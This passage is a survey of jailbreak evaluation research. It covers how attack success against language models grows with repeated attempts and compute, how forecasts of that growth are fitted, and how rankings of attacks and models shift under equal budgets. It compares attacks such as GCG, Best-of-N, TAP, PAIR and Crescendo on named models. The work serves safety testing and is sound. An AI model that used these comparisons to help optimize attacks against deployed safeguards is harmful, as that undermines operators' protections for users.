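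Across all the attacks and models, reading more responses cut the computation needed to match the original attack's average harm score by up to a factor of 100. At equal computation, it raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Reading 100 to 200 responses matched the original harm score with the least computation. For higher scores, the best number was close to 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

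False alarms by the judge don't explain the gain in this test. Two people checked 400 responses that the judge had marked as harmful and found that many were not. Correcting for this lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 57% with one response, but only from 96% to 95% with 50, because most successful attacks had produced several harmful responses.

The long searches also improved prompts less than the compute they used would suggest. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompts from each step with the first one and found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved on it. PAIR reads a response at every step, so some of its apparent progress may come from having more attempts.

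### New prompts or repeated responses?

Repeated responses to a bad prompt are wasted, so an evaluator also has to decide when to move on. Suppose half of all prompts never work and the other half work on 20% of attempts. Each new prompt uses as much of the budget as four responses, and the total budget is equivalent to 50 responses. With r responses per prompt, the evaluator can try 50/(4 + r) prompts, and each prompt succeeds at least once with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ʳ).

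| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 65% |
| 6 | 5 | 90% |
| 46 | 1 | 50% |

Reading one response per prompt uses most of the budget on making prompts, while reading 46 uses the whole budget on one prompt that may never work. If making new prompts used none of the budget, it would be best to read one response to each.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt. Biroli fitted a mathematical model to attacks on five small open models. The fitted model implies that sampling more responses to the same variant is worthwhile only if a response takes less compute than a new variant, and that returns diminish beyond a number of responses that depends on the target. This number is about 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. This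 is consistent with the 100 to 200 responses that Beyer and colleagues recommend, because a GCG prompt can take thousands of times as much compute as a response, while a random variant takes little. Biroli's model also doesn't cover attacks that refine their prompts, such as GCG.

How the evaluator spreads the responses over a search may matter less. Beyer and colleagues compared reading them all at the end, spacing them evenly over the steps and concentrating them in the last few steps, and found small differences for the same budget. In related work on attacks through conversation, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy can work about as well as using a pool of different strategies.

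### Tests that run once and read one response

Running one long GCG search and reading only one response is probably a poor use of a fixed budget. Several short runs can find a better suffix in the same number of steps, at least with good selection among them, and reading more responses can reveal successes that a single response misses.

The two improvements are easy to combine. Suppose the evaluator attacks one request with ten runs of 30 steps and four continuations of 50. By Beyer and colleagues' measurements for GCG, those 500 steps take as much compute as 46,000 responses. Sampling 50 responses to each of the fourteen suffixes adds 700, or 1.5%. It also lets the evaluator test every candidate on the model instead of guessing from the loss, so the choice of a final suffix matters less.

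Neither study tested this combination, and its gains may be smaller than the sum of the two, because a suffix that BOSS rescues by better selection might also have worked on the third or fourth response. Both studies optimized their prompts on open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the best split for a large current model could be quite different.

The balance also changes if the attacker can get only a few responses from the target. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot with a suffix made on an open model can run as many optimization steps as they like in private, but the operator can see every attempt on the chatbot and may block the account. A long private search followed by one attempt is then a sensible attack. Its success rate is a useful measure of the risk from that attacker, but it doesn't show how the model would hold up against someone who can try 50 times. On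 the deeply aligned Llama 2, the success rate after the same 250 steps of search would be 4% with one attempt and 52% with 50.

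## How does measured success grow with the number of attempts?

When an attacker repeats attempts on one request, the chance of at least one success rises quickly. The success rate over a whole test set usually rises much more slowly, because attacks succeed on the easy requests first and the hard ones remain. Two models with the same success rate at one attempt can therefore have very different rates at a hundred.

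### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement. Its attack makes new random changes to the request on each attempt, such as shuffling letters and changing capitalization. The attack doesn't use the results of earlier attempts, so the curve of its success rate shows the effect of the number of attempts alone.

The main test used 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 attempts on each. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers read every one it flagged because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a judge's false positives also accumulate over many attempts. To estimate the success rate for fewer attempts, the researchers resampled the recorded attempts in random order 100 times and averaged the results.

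Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt with the unchanged request succeeded on 0.6% of requests, or one in 159. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% with 100 attempts and 89% with 10,000. The 100-attempt test on GPT-4o cost only $9.

Randomly changing the prompt gave Best-of-N 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of plain repetition at 500 attempts on the three models that Hughes and colleagues highlight. But few of the prompts it found were reliable. When the researchers resent the successful text prompts, only about 30% of the responses were harmful on average, so many of the original successes also depended on chance.

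These models date from 2024. In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, Hughes and colleagues add that the attack also works on reasoning models such as o1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran a version of it on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. The attack succeeded on 93% or 89% of requests within 1,000 attempts, depending on the judge. They left out the most expensive frontier models, such as GPT-5.2, because of the cost.

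Hughes and colleagues found that for most models the curve is close to a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where a and b are constants that differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two figures above imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left-hand side by about 1.9. This would put the success rate at 1,000 attempts near 62%. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

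### Why unequal requests produce a power law

A power law is surprising here. For a single request with success probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k, much faster than a power law.

The slower decline comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. After k attempts, at least one has almost certainly succeeded if p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly none has if p is well below 1/k. The share of requests with no success is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to a power of 1/k, the average failure rate follows a power law even though the failure rate for any single request does not.

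Feng and colleagues describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},$$

and its mean is α/(α + β). Multiplying this density by (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that k attempts fail, only raises the second exponent by k. The average over all requests is therefore a ratio of two Beta functions, the constants that make such densities add up to 1:

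$$1-\text{ASR@}k = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the approximation holds for large k. When the success rate is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, so the exponent b in the fit by Hughes and colleagues corresponds to α.

In each of three example test sets, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. In the first, every request has a success probability of p = 0.1. In the second, p follows Beta(1, 9), and the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is exactly 9/(9 + k). In the third, p follows Beta(0.1, 0.9), so about half of the requests have p below 0.001 and a few succeed almost every time.

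| Attempts per request | Equal difficulty | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 26% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 92% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 53% |

After 100 failures on a request, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is still 10% under equal difficulty, 0.9% under Beta(1, 9), and 0.1% under Beta(0.1, 0.9). The chance is lower in the two Beta cases because a long run of failures is evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, not because the attempts get worse.

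A real curve can come close to the middle case. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, using random character changes. Against Llama-3.1-8B without extra defences, the success rate was 11% at one attempt, 50% at ten and 89% at a hundred. If all the requests were equally difficult, we would expect almost 100% at a hundred attempts.

Distributions other than the Beta can also produce a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proved that any distribution of per-attempt success probabilities p produces a power law with exponent b if its density near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They examined the data from Hughes and colleagues and found this shape near zero for every model except Llama 3 8B, whose success rate had risen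 faster than a power law. The attack had broken every request on that model within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

Hughes and colleagues also ranked the requests by how many attempts each took. The rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on the request, so a test set with a different mix of requests would produce a different curve for the same model.

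### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues use this theory to forecast success at budgets that are too expensive to test. Their method, SABER, makes n attempts on every request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make these counts most likely. It then starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and extends it with the power law:

$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

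Suppose attacks have succeeded on 75% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.37. The share of requests with no success after 1,000 attempts is then forecast to be 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7%, so the forecast success rate is about 89%.

The baseline in the comparison takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a probability of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never succeed. This makes the forecast too low whenever some of those requests have a small but nonzero chance of success.

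Feng and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The abstract and the twelve errors in the results table both give this 1.66-point average, but the introduction gives 1.25. Another passage gives 1.8 points for SABER and 9.4 for the baseline, apparently at the same budgets.

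The average also includes six easy cases out of the twelve combinations, in which the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97%, so a forecast of 100% would have been off by less than 3 points. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the baseline. SABER's worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%.

The fitted parameters also explain why one attack can overtake another. ADV-LLM, one of the three attacks, is the suffix-writing model that Sun and colleagues trained. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it did better than random text changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, it reached 75% and the random changes reached 93%. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. Halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is about 76 times as many for ADV-LLM and 6.5 times for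 the random changes. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. In three tests with 200 attempts per request, the estimates for reaching 95% success were 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

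### Where a forecast can go wrong

SABER assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. The experiment by Feng and colleagues can't test this, because they collected 10,000 independent samples per request and used them for both the forecasts and the true success rates. Their results show that the extrapolation works when the assumption holds.

Repeated attempts can duplicate one another without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues discovered that one of their own attacks had sent the same prompt 100 times under greedy decoding, so the 100 attempts were effectively one. They recommend counting the distinct responses to each request. A low count may mean that the attempts were duplicates, but a defence that blocks every attempt with the same refusal also produces a low count.

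The shape of the distribution is harder to check. Feng and colleagues report that the Beta distribution passed their statistical tests in nine of twelve combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with one combination of attack and defence. They fitted a Beta distribution with an added share of unbreakable requests, which gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts, while the measured rate was 67%. Since the fit couldn't reproduce the data it came from, they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

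Biroli tested longer-range forecasts on two small Qwen models, using at most 100 variants of each prompt to predict results at 10,000. The Beta forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. Biroli's own forecasting model, with five parameters instead of two, was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. In that model, difficulty is roughly log-normal (the logarithm of p follows a bell curve). This implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the curve for the unbroken share has no fixed exponent. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred.

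If real difficulty is closer to log-normal, a power law fitted to a small test will make models look too robust at large budgets. Other forecasts have also tended to underestimate success. Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low and only two were too high, and the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the weakest models. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a different method of fitting the distribution, proposed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, consistently underestimates the success probabilities.

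The size of the test set also affects the shape of the curve. The unbroken share of 400 requests is an average of 400 exponential curves. Once most requests have been broken, the hardest one dominates the average, and the unbroken share falls exponentially. In Biroli's data, this change came later when the test set was larger, though some researchers have reported it as a property of the attack. The exception that Schaeffer and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B may have the same cause, since a larger test set might have included requests that the attack couldn't break within the budget.

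Unbreakable requests cause the opposite error, because a Beta distribution implies that every request eventually breaks, so the forecast always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a share π of the requests is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Zhang and colleagues measured a curve of this kind. They disguised each request in a fixed way and placed a classifier in front of Llama-3.1-8B to block harmful prompts. The success rate was 26% at one attempt, 53% at ten and only 58% at a hundred. The disguised prompt was the same every time, so if the classifier blocked it once, repeating it did not help.

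A test with few attempts per request can't reliably tell unbreakable requests from very difficult ones. Suppose 20 requests in a test set each have a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. After 100 attempts on each, about 18 will still look unbreakable. About 13 will have been broken after 1,000 attempts, and practically all after 10,000. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) makes the general point that n attempts per request determine only the first n moments of the distribution of difficulty (its mean, the mean of its square and so on), however many requests the test contains. Any forecast beyond n attempts therefore depends partly on the shape the evaluator assumes for that distribution.

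In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. That design is efficient if the Beta distribution is correct, but an evaluator can learn little about whether it is from ten attempts per request. An evaluator could make ten attempts on most requests and several hundred on a random subset, then check the forecast against the subset.

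Even the measured starting point can be unstable when a defence is strong. Zhang and colleagues took a test in which about 0.2% of attempts succeeded and repeated it with a new random seed and different hardware. The share of successful attempts barely changed, but the success rate at 100 attempts fell from 15% to 8%. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, that rate depends heavily on whether the successes fall on many requests or a few.

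SABER also assumes that neither the attacker nor the operator adapts. When Hughes and colleagues changed their attack by putting a long series of examples of compliance before each request, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the original attack would not have predicted this drop. An operator can also stop the attempts early by blocking the attacker's account. A forecast for 10,000 attempts is therefore most relevant to attackers who run the model themselves or can spread their attempts over many accounts.

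### Restarts and searches that learn

The number of attempts also matters for attacks that optimize their prompts. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) add a suffix of invisible characters to a request and improve it by random search. They search in up to five rounds of 10,000 steps, with warm starts from other requests after the first round. They then sample several responses to the finished prompt and call these repetitions restarts, although they do not repeat the search.

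The attack succeeded on 100% of 50 requests for Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, 98% for Llama-2-7B and 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Successes usually came within three responses on Vicuna-13B, while Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B typically took up to ten and Llama-3.1-8B took more. Most successes on Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B came in the first two rounds of search, while those on the two Llama models were concentrated in the second to fourth. Mistral-7B needed few rounds but many responses, so an evaluator who limited only rounds or only responses could get a different ranking of the models. The response and round counts cover only successful attacks, which makes Llama-3.1-8B look easier to attack than it was, because the attack failed on a fifth of its requests.

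*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar curve for an evolutionary search over invented conversations that lead up to the harmful request. A judge rates each response from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of 50 requests for which a response scored at least 4 (nearly complete harmful instructions) or a full 5.

| Target model | Score of at least 4, after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score of 5, after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
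|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |

By the looser standard, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B are at or near saturation after ten attempts, so a test that started at 50 couldn't distinguish them. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' conclusion that attempts beyond 50 bring little benefit holds for the weaker models by that standard. On gpt-oss-120B, however, the share of requests with a score of 5 rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts and by another 26 between 50 and 100.

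This search learns from its failures, so its attempts aren't independent. On gpt-oss-120B, the share of requests still scoring below 4 fell from 60% at ten attempts to 26% at 50. A power law through these two points gives about 18% at 100 attempts, but the measured share was 10%. The search may have been improving as it went, though the gap is only about four of the 50 requests. A set with few very hard requests could also produce the same curve.

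For the leading models of 2026, the available evidence also comes from attacks that revise their prompts, and it shows only part of how success grows with the number of attempts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step of the search, as did 364 of 670 against the newer Fable 5.1. New successes had fallen sharply by the third step. The study concludes that deeper search brings diminishing returns because the easy successes come first.

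If requests differ in difficulty, successes will be concentrated in the early steps even if every step is as good as the first. In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) example, the first attempt accounts for 38% of the successes in the first ten. The early concentration therefore doesn't show that refinement is useless or that the curve is about to level off. To find out whether refinement helps, an evaluator could compare a second step of refinement with a fresh first step on the requests that failed at the first step.

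## Do comparisons between attacks and between models survive equal budgets?

When researchers give every attack the same budget, the ranking of the attacks often changes, although some large differences remain. Some differences between models also persist at every budget tested. In other cases, which of two models ranks higher depends on the attack, the number of attempts or the judge. "The same budget" can mean several things, since an attack may make fewer calls to the target model by making many calls to another model.

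### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on an old drug are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, because they measure survival over different periods. Similarly, two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate the same quantity, and if the requests and the judge measure that quantity accurately.

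Their main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B-Chat, in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. It drew eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to evaluate. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the judge evaluated a single response to the final suffix. The 89% is therefore roughly an ASR@392, while the 31% is an ASR@1.

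Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also testing 392 of the suffixes that GCG produces during its search. This would equalize the number of attempts but not the computation. According to Beyer and colleagues' measurements on a similar model, 500 steps of GCG take over a hundred times as much computation as generating 392 responses. The original comparison therefore gave GCG fewer attempts but more computation than the other method.

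Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at each temperature setting (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but gave others a small chance instead of almost none, which adds up over 49 responses.

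Papers can use the same label for different quantities. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompt templates works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### Repeating the request as a baseline

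If collecting many responses raises the success rate, an elaborate attack should at least beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B-Chat with 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 attacks. That study gave each attack about 50 attempts, but its baseline sent each unmodified request only once and succeeded on 31%. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, the baseline rose to 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, with a margin of error of four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

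The comparison between 83% and 88% is approximate because the two studies used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers them hasn't failed. High temperatures can also produce incoherent text that a judge may misclassify. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unchanged requests, at the more usual temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 100% by a keyword rule but 50% by a language-model judge. Llama 2 7B rarely complies on the first try, so even 50% is a high baseline.

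Some recent work still gives attacks unequal numbers of trials. In *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave their own methods five trials per request and counted the request as a success if any trial succeeded, while four of the five competing attacks had one trial. They explain that these four always produce the same input, so repeating them would add little. On Claude Haiku 4.5, their best method succeeded on 39.7% of requests and the best competitor on 6.8%.

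The extra trials can't account for the whole gap. If every request were equally difficult, a single trial would need a success rate of about 9.6% to reach 39.7% in five, and if difficulty varied, the single-trial rate would have to be higher. The method is therefore ahead even with one trial, but its lead could be as small as 1.4-fold, compared with nearly sixfold with five trials. Reza and colleagues report that averaging over the five trials lowers their success rates but leaves the overall trends similar.

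Some benchmarks keep unequal budgets on purpose. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its original paper, because a shared limit might make a method work differently than intended. This is a good way to check whether published results can be reproduced, but it doesn't show which attack makes better use of a given budget.

### Conversational attacks with 50 interactions and with 10

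Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare five attacks that lead a conversation gradually towards a harmful request. They tested the attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench in two settings, counting one message to the target model and its reply as an interaction. In the generous setting, each attack followed its original design with up to 50 interactions. In the limited setting, each attack had at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts.

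Each attack originally came with its own judge, so Zhang and colleagues also applied a common standard, counting an attempt as a success only when three judges all agreed. The table combines their results for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

| Attack | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 interactions | All three judges, 50 interactions | All three judges, 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA (Chain of Attack) | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
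| FITD (Foot-in-the-Door) | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

When the budget shrank, the success rate measured by each attack's own judge fell by 35 percentage points for CoA, 25 for XTeaming and 20 for ActorBreaker, but hardly changed for Crescendo. This is probably because the first three rely on new plans or backtracking. With the larger budget, XTeaming could restart with up to ten strategies and ActorBreaker with up to five plans, while CoA could backtrack repeatedly. Crescendo has one fixed strategy and never restarts, so the smaller budget restricted it less.

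ActorBreaker's restarts helped less than five independent runs would have. If a single plan had a 15.1% chance of succeeding on each request, five independent plans would succeed at least once on 56% of requests (1 − 0.849⁵). The measured rate was 35.2%, which suggests that different plans tended to fail on the same requests.

Using a common judging standard changed the ranking even more than cutting the budget did. With a budget of 50 interactions, the common standard moved CoA from first place to third and FITD from second place to last place. Cutting the budget then moved Crescendo from fourth to second and ActorBreaker from second to fourth. In the final ranking, XTeaming leads on GPT-5, and Crescendo leads on the other three target models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Under the original settings and judges, Crescendo had been the weakest attack on GPT-5.

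This may be somewhat unfair to CoA and FITD. An attack that stops as soon as its own lenient judge accepts a response can't use the rest of its budget to satisfy a stricter judge. A fairer test would use the common judge to guide every attack from the start.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether restarts need explicitly different strategies. They ran two attacks up to 15 times on each request, dropping requests once they succeeded. One attack used Crescendo's method of writing messages, with a single strategy and a high temperature. The other used XTeaming's method, with a different prepared strategy for every run. The attacks were otherwise the same. Crescendo's method reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while the rate for XTeaming's method rose more gradually and ended at a similar level.

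The prepared strategies made the opening messages only slightly more varied. Against Llama 3 70B, the average similarity between opening messages from different runs was 0.76 for XTeaming and 0.78 for Crescendo, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Over all turns, the average was 0.78 for both. Conversations that started differently apparently converged as they approached the same harmful request. Crescendo's method also writes better messages, so the test doesn't show that prepared strategies are useless. Comparing 15 XTeaming runs that share one strategy with 15 that each use a different one would isolate the effect of the strategies.

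### A shared limit on calls to the target model

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) limits each of 11 attacks to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every response counts as a call, including refusals and those an attack collects while warming up. The paper measures budgets in calls because every attack has to make them, the operator can see them, and outsiders can't measure the computation inside a commercial model. Each attack stops at its first success, so one test gives the success rate at every budget up to 100 calls.

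The table shows average success rates for five attacks on 100 requests. The target models were two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o. ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite the request, then places the result in a prepared scenario. Rainbow Teaming is an archive search in the style of MAP-Elites.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
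|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget on these models, but the order below it depends on the call limit. TAP is ahead of Best-of-N at five calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100, so a paper could truthfully report either attack as the better one, depending on the limit it used. Among the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked this way, PAIR is last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

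Simple methods did well. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates written by people, succeeded on an average of 91.2% of requests with at most eight calls. Among the other methods, only ReNeLLM did better, even after 100 calls. The call limit doesn't count the work of writing the templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

ReNeLLM's lead did not carry over to all newer models. In a second test with 20 calls and a different judge, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-5 and ReNeLLM on 31%. TAP also led on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 43% to 21%, but ReNeLLM led on Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 54% to 12%. The new judge can't fully explain TAP's leads, because ReNeLLM still beat TAP by 96% to 60% on gpt-oss-20b in the same test. CodeAttack fell to 33% on GPT-5 and to 11% on both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An equal budget therefore supports comparing two attacks on a particular target model,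 but the order may not hold on another model.

### How stable the new rankings are

He and colleagues checked their curves by resampling the requests 2,000 times. The curves kept their general shapes, but the confidence intervals of some attacks overlapped. The check also doesn't measure how much results vary when an attack is run again.

That variation could be large. Against gpt-oss-120b, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on none of HarmBench's 200 requests but on 47 of the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another test set, with the same attacker model. Rainbow Teaming first builds an archive and then reuses what it learned on the individual requests. A bad archive may have caused all 200 HarmBench attacks to fail. Resampling those requests would give 0% every time, so only a new run with a new archive could show whether the starting phase was the cause.

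The attacker model also affects how the attacks rank. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, Rainbow Teaming's average on JailbreakBench fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, which moved it from third to fifth among the eight ranked attacks. PAIR's average rose from 54.4% to 62.6%. On HarmBench, AutoDAN's average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. These changes are larger than many of the gaps between attacks.

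Some gaps are too large for such changes to explain easily. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared two ways of varying a prompt against one defence on Llama-3.1-8B. Going from one query to 100 raised the success rate by 62 points for one kind of variation and by only 3 for the other. Both used the same number of queries on the same defended model, so the difference must come from the kind of variation.

### Equal calls or equal computation?

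An attack that needs few calls to the target may need many calls to its attacker model. For a 60% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target per request and an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker model. PAIR needed up to 13 calls to the target but 7.1 to the attacker model. ReNeLLM is better for someone who fears being blocked by the target's operator, and PAIR may be better for someone who runs both models and pays for the computation.

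*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they take, including those of the attacker model and the judge. On one version of Tulu 3, an open model, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten steps, and a random choice among eight prompt templates succeeded on 67%. But the templates needed only about half as much computation as PAIR to reach 50% success, while GCG needed about 13 times as much as the templates.

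### Differences between models that persist

In the MT-JailBench results, GPT-5 is harder to break than GPT-4o for all five attacks, with 50 interactions and with 10. This holds under both the attacks' own judges and the common standard. The direction of the difference is well supported, but its size varies with the attack and the budget. By CoA's own judge, the two models are 11 points apart with 50 interactions and 35 points apart with 10. By Crescendo's own judge, they are 50 and 55 points apart. Someone who ran only CoA with 50 interactions could easily conclude that GPT-5 was a minor improvement. Zhang and colleagues also caution that results for commercial models may reflect filters around the model as well as the model itself.

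Heavy sampling doesn't always erase a difference between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) ran Best-of-N with up to 7,200 samples on Llama 2 7B. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests against the undefended model, 14% with the paper's defence, and 22% and 58% with two other defences. The success rate against the undefended model was already 91% after 1,200 samples, so a larger budget could add little. However, Best-of-N doesn't adapt to a defence, and Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive searches can undo results like this one.

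Ehghaghi and colleagues also found a stable order among four versions of Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. The base model was the easiest to break. The version that had only learned from example answers was the most robust, and two later stages of training made it less so. All three attacks gave the same order after ten steps, apart from ties:

| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
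|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Training on preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Training with checkable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Three such different attacks agree on the order, so it is less likely to depend on how one search works. The last two stages are close together under GCG and PAIR, so the evidence for their order is weaker than for the rest.

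### Model rankings that change

Other pairs of models swap ranks when the attack changes, even though both models face the same budget. In each cell of the following table, the first figure is for the first model in the row.

| Models | Budget | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / gpt-oss-120b | 100 calls | Best-of-N: 54.5% / 71.0% | TAP: 85.0% / 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro / Grok 4.1 Fast | 20 interactions | Crescendo: 62.9% / 49.7% | XTeaming: 40.3% / 62.3% |
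| GPT-5 / Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 interactions | Crescendo: 25.2% / 30.8% | XTeaming: 32.7% / 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B / its safety-trained version | 10 steps | GCG: 36% / 67% | PAIR: 98% / 75% |

The first row comes from He and colleagues, the second and third from MT-JailBench, and the last from Ehghaghi and colleagues. The reversal between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b is far too large to be chance. TAP revises its prompts in response to the target's answers, and He and colleagues suggest that the very uniform refusals of the gpt-oss models provide little useful feedback for some attacks of this type. Best-of-N doesn't revise its prompts in response to answers, so uniform refusals don't hinder it. If this explains the reversal, gpt-oss-120b mainly resists searches that need feedback.

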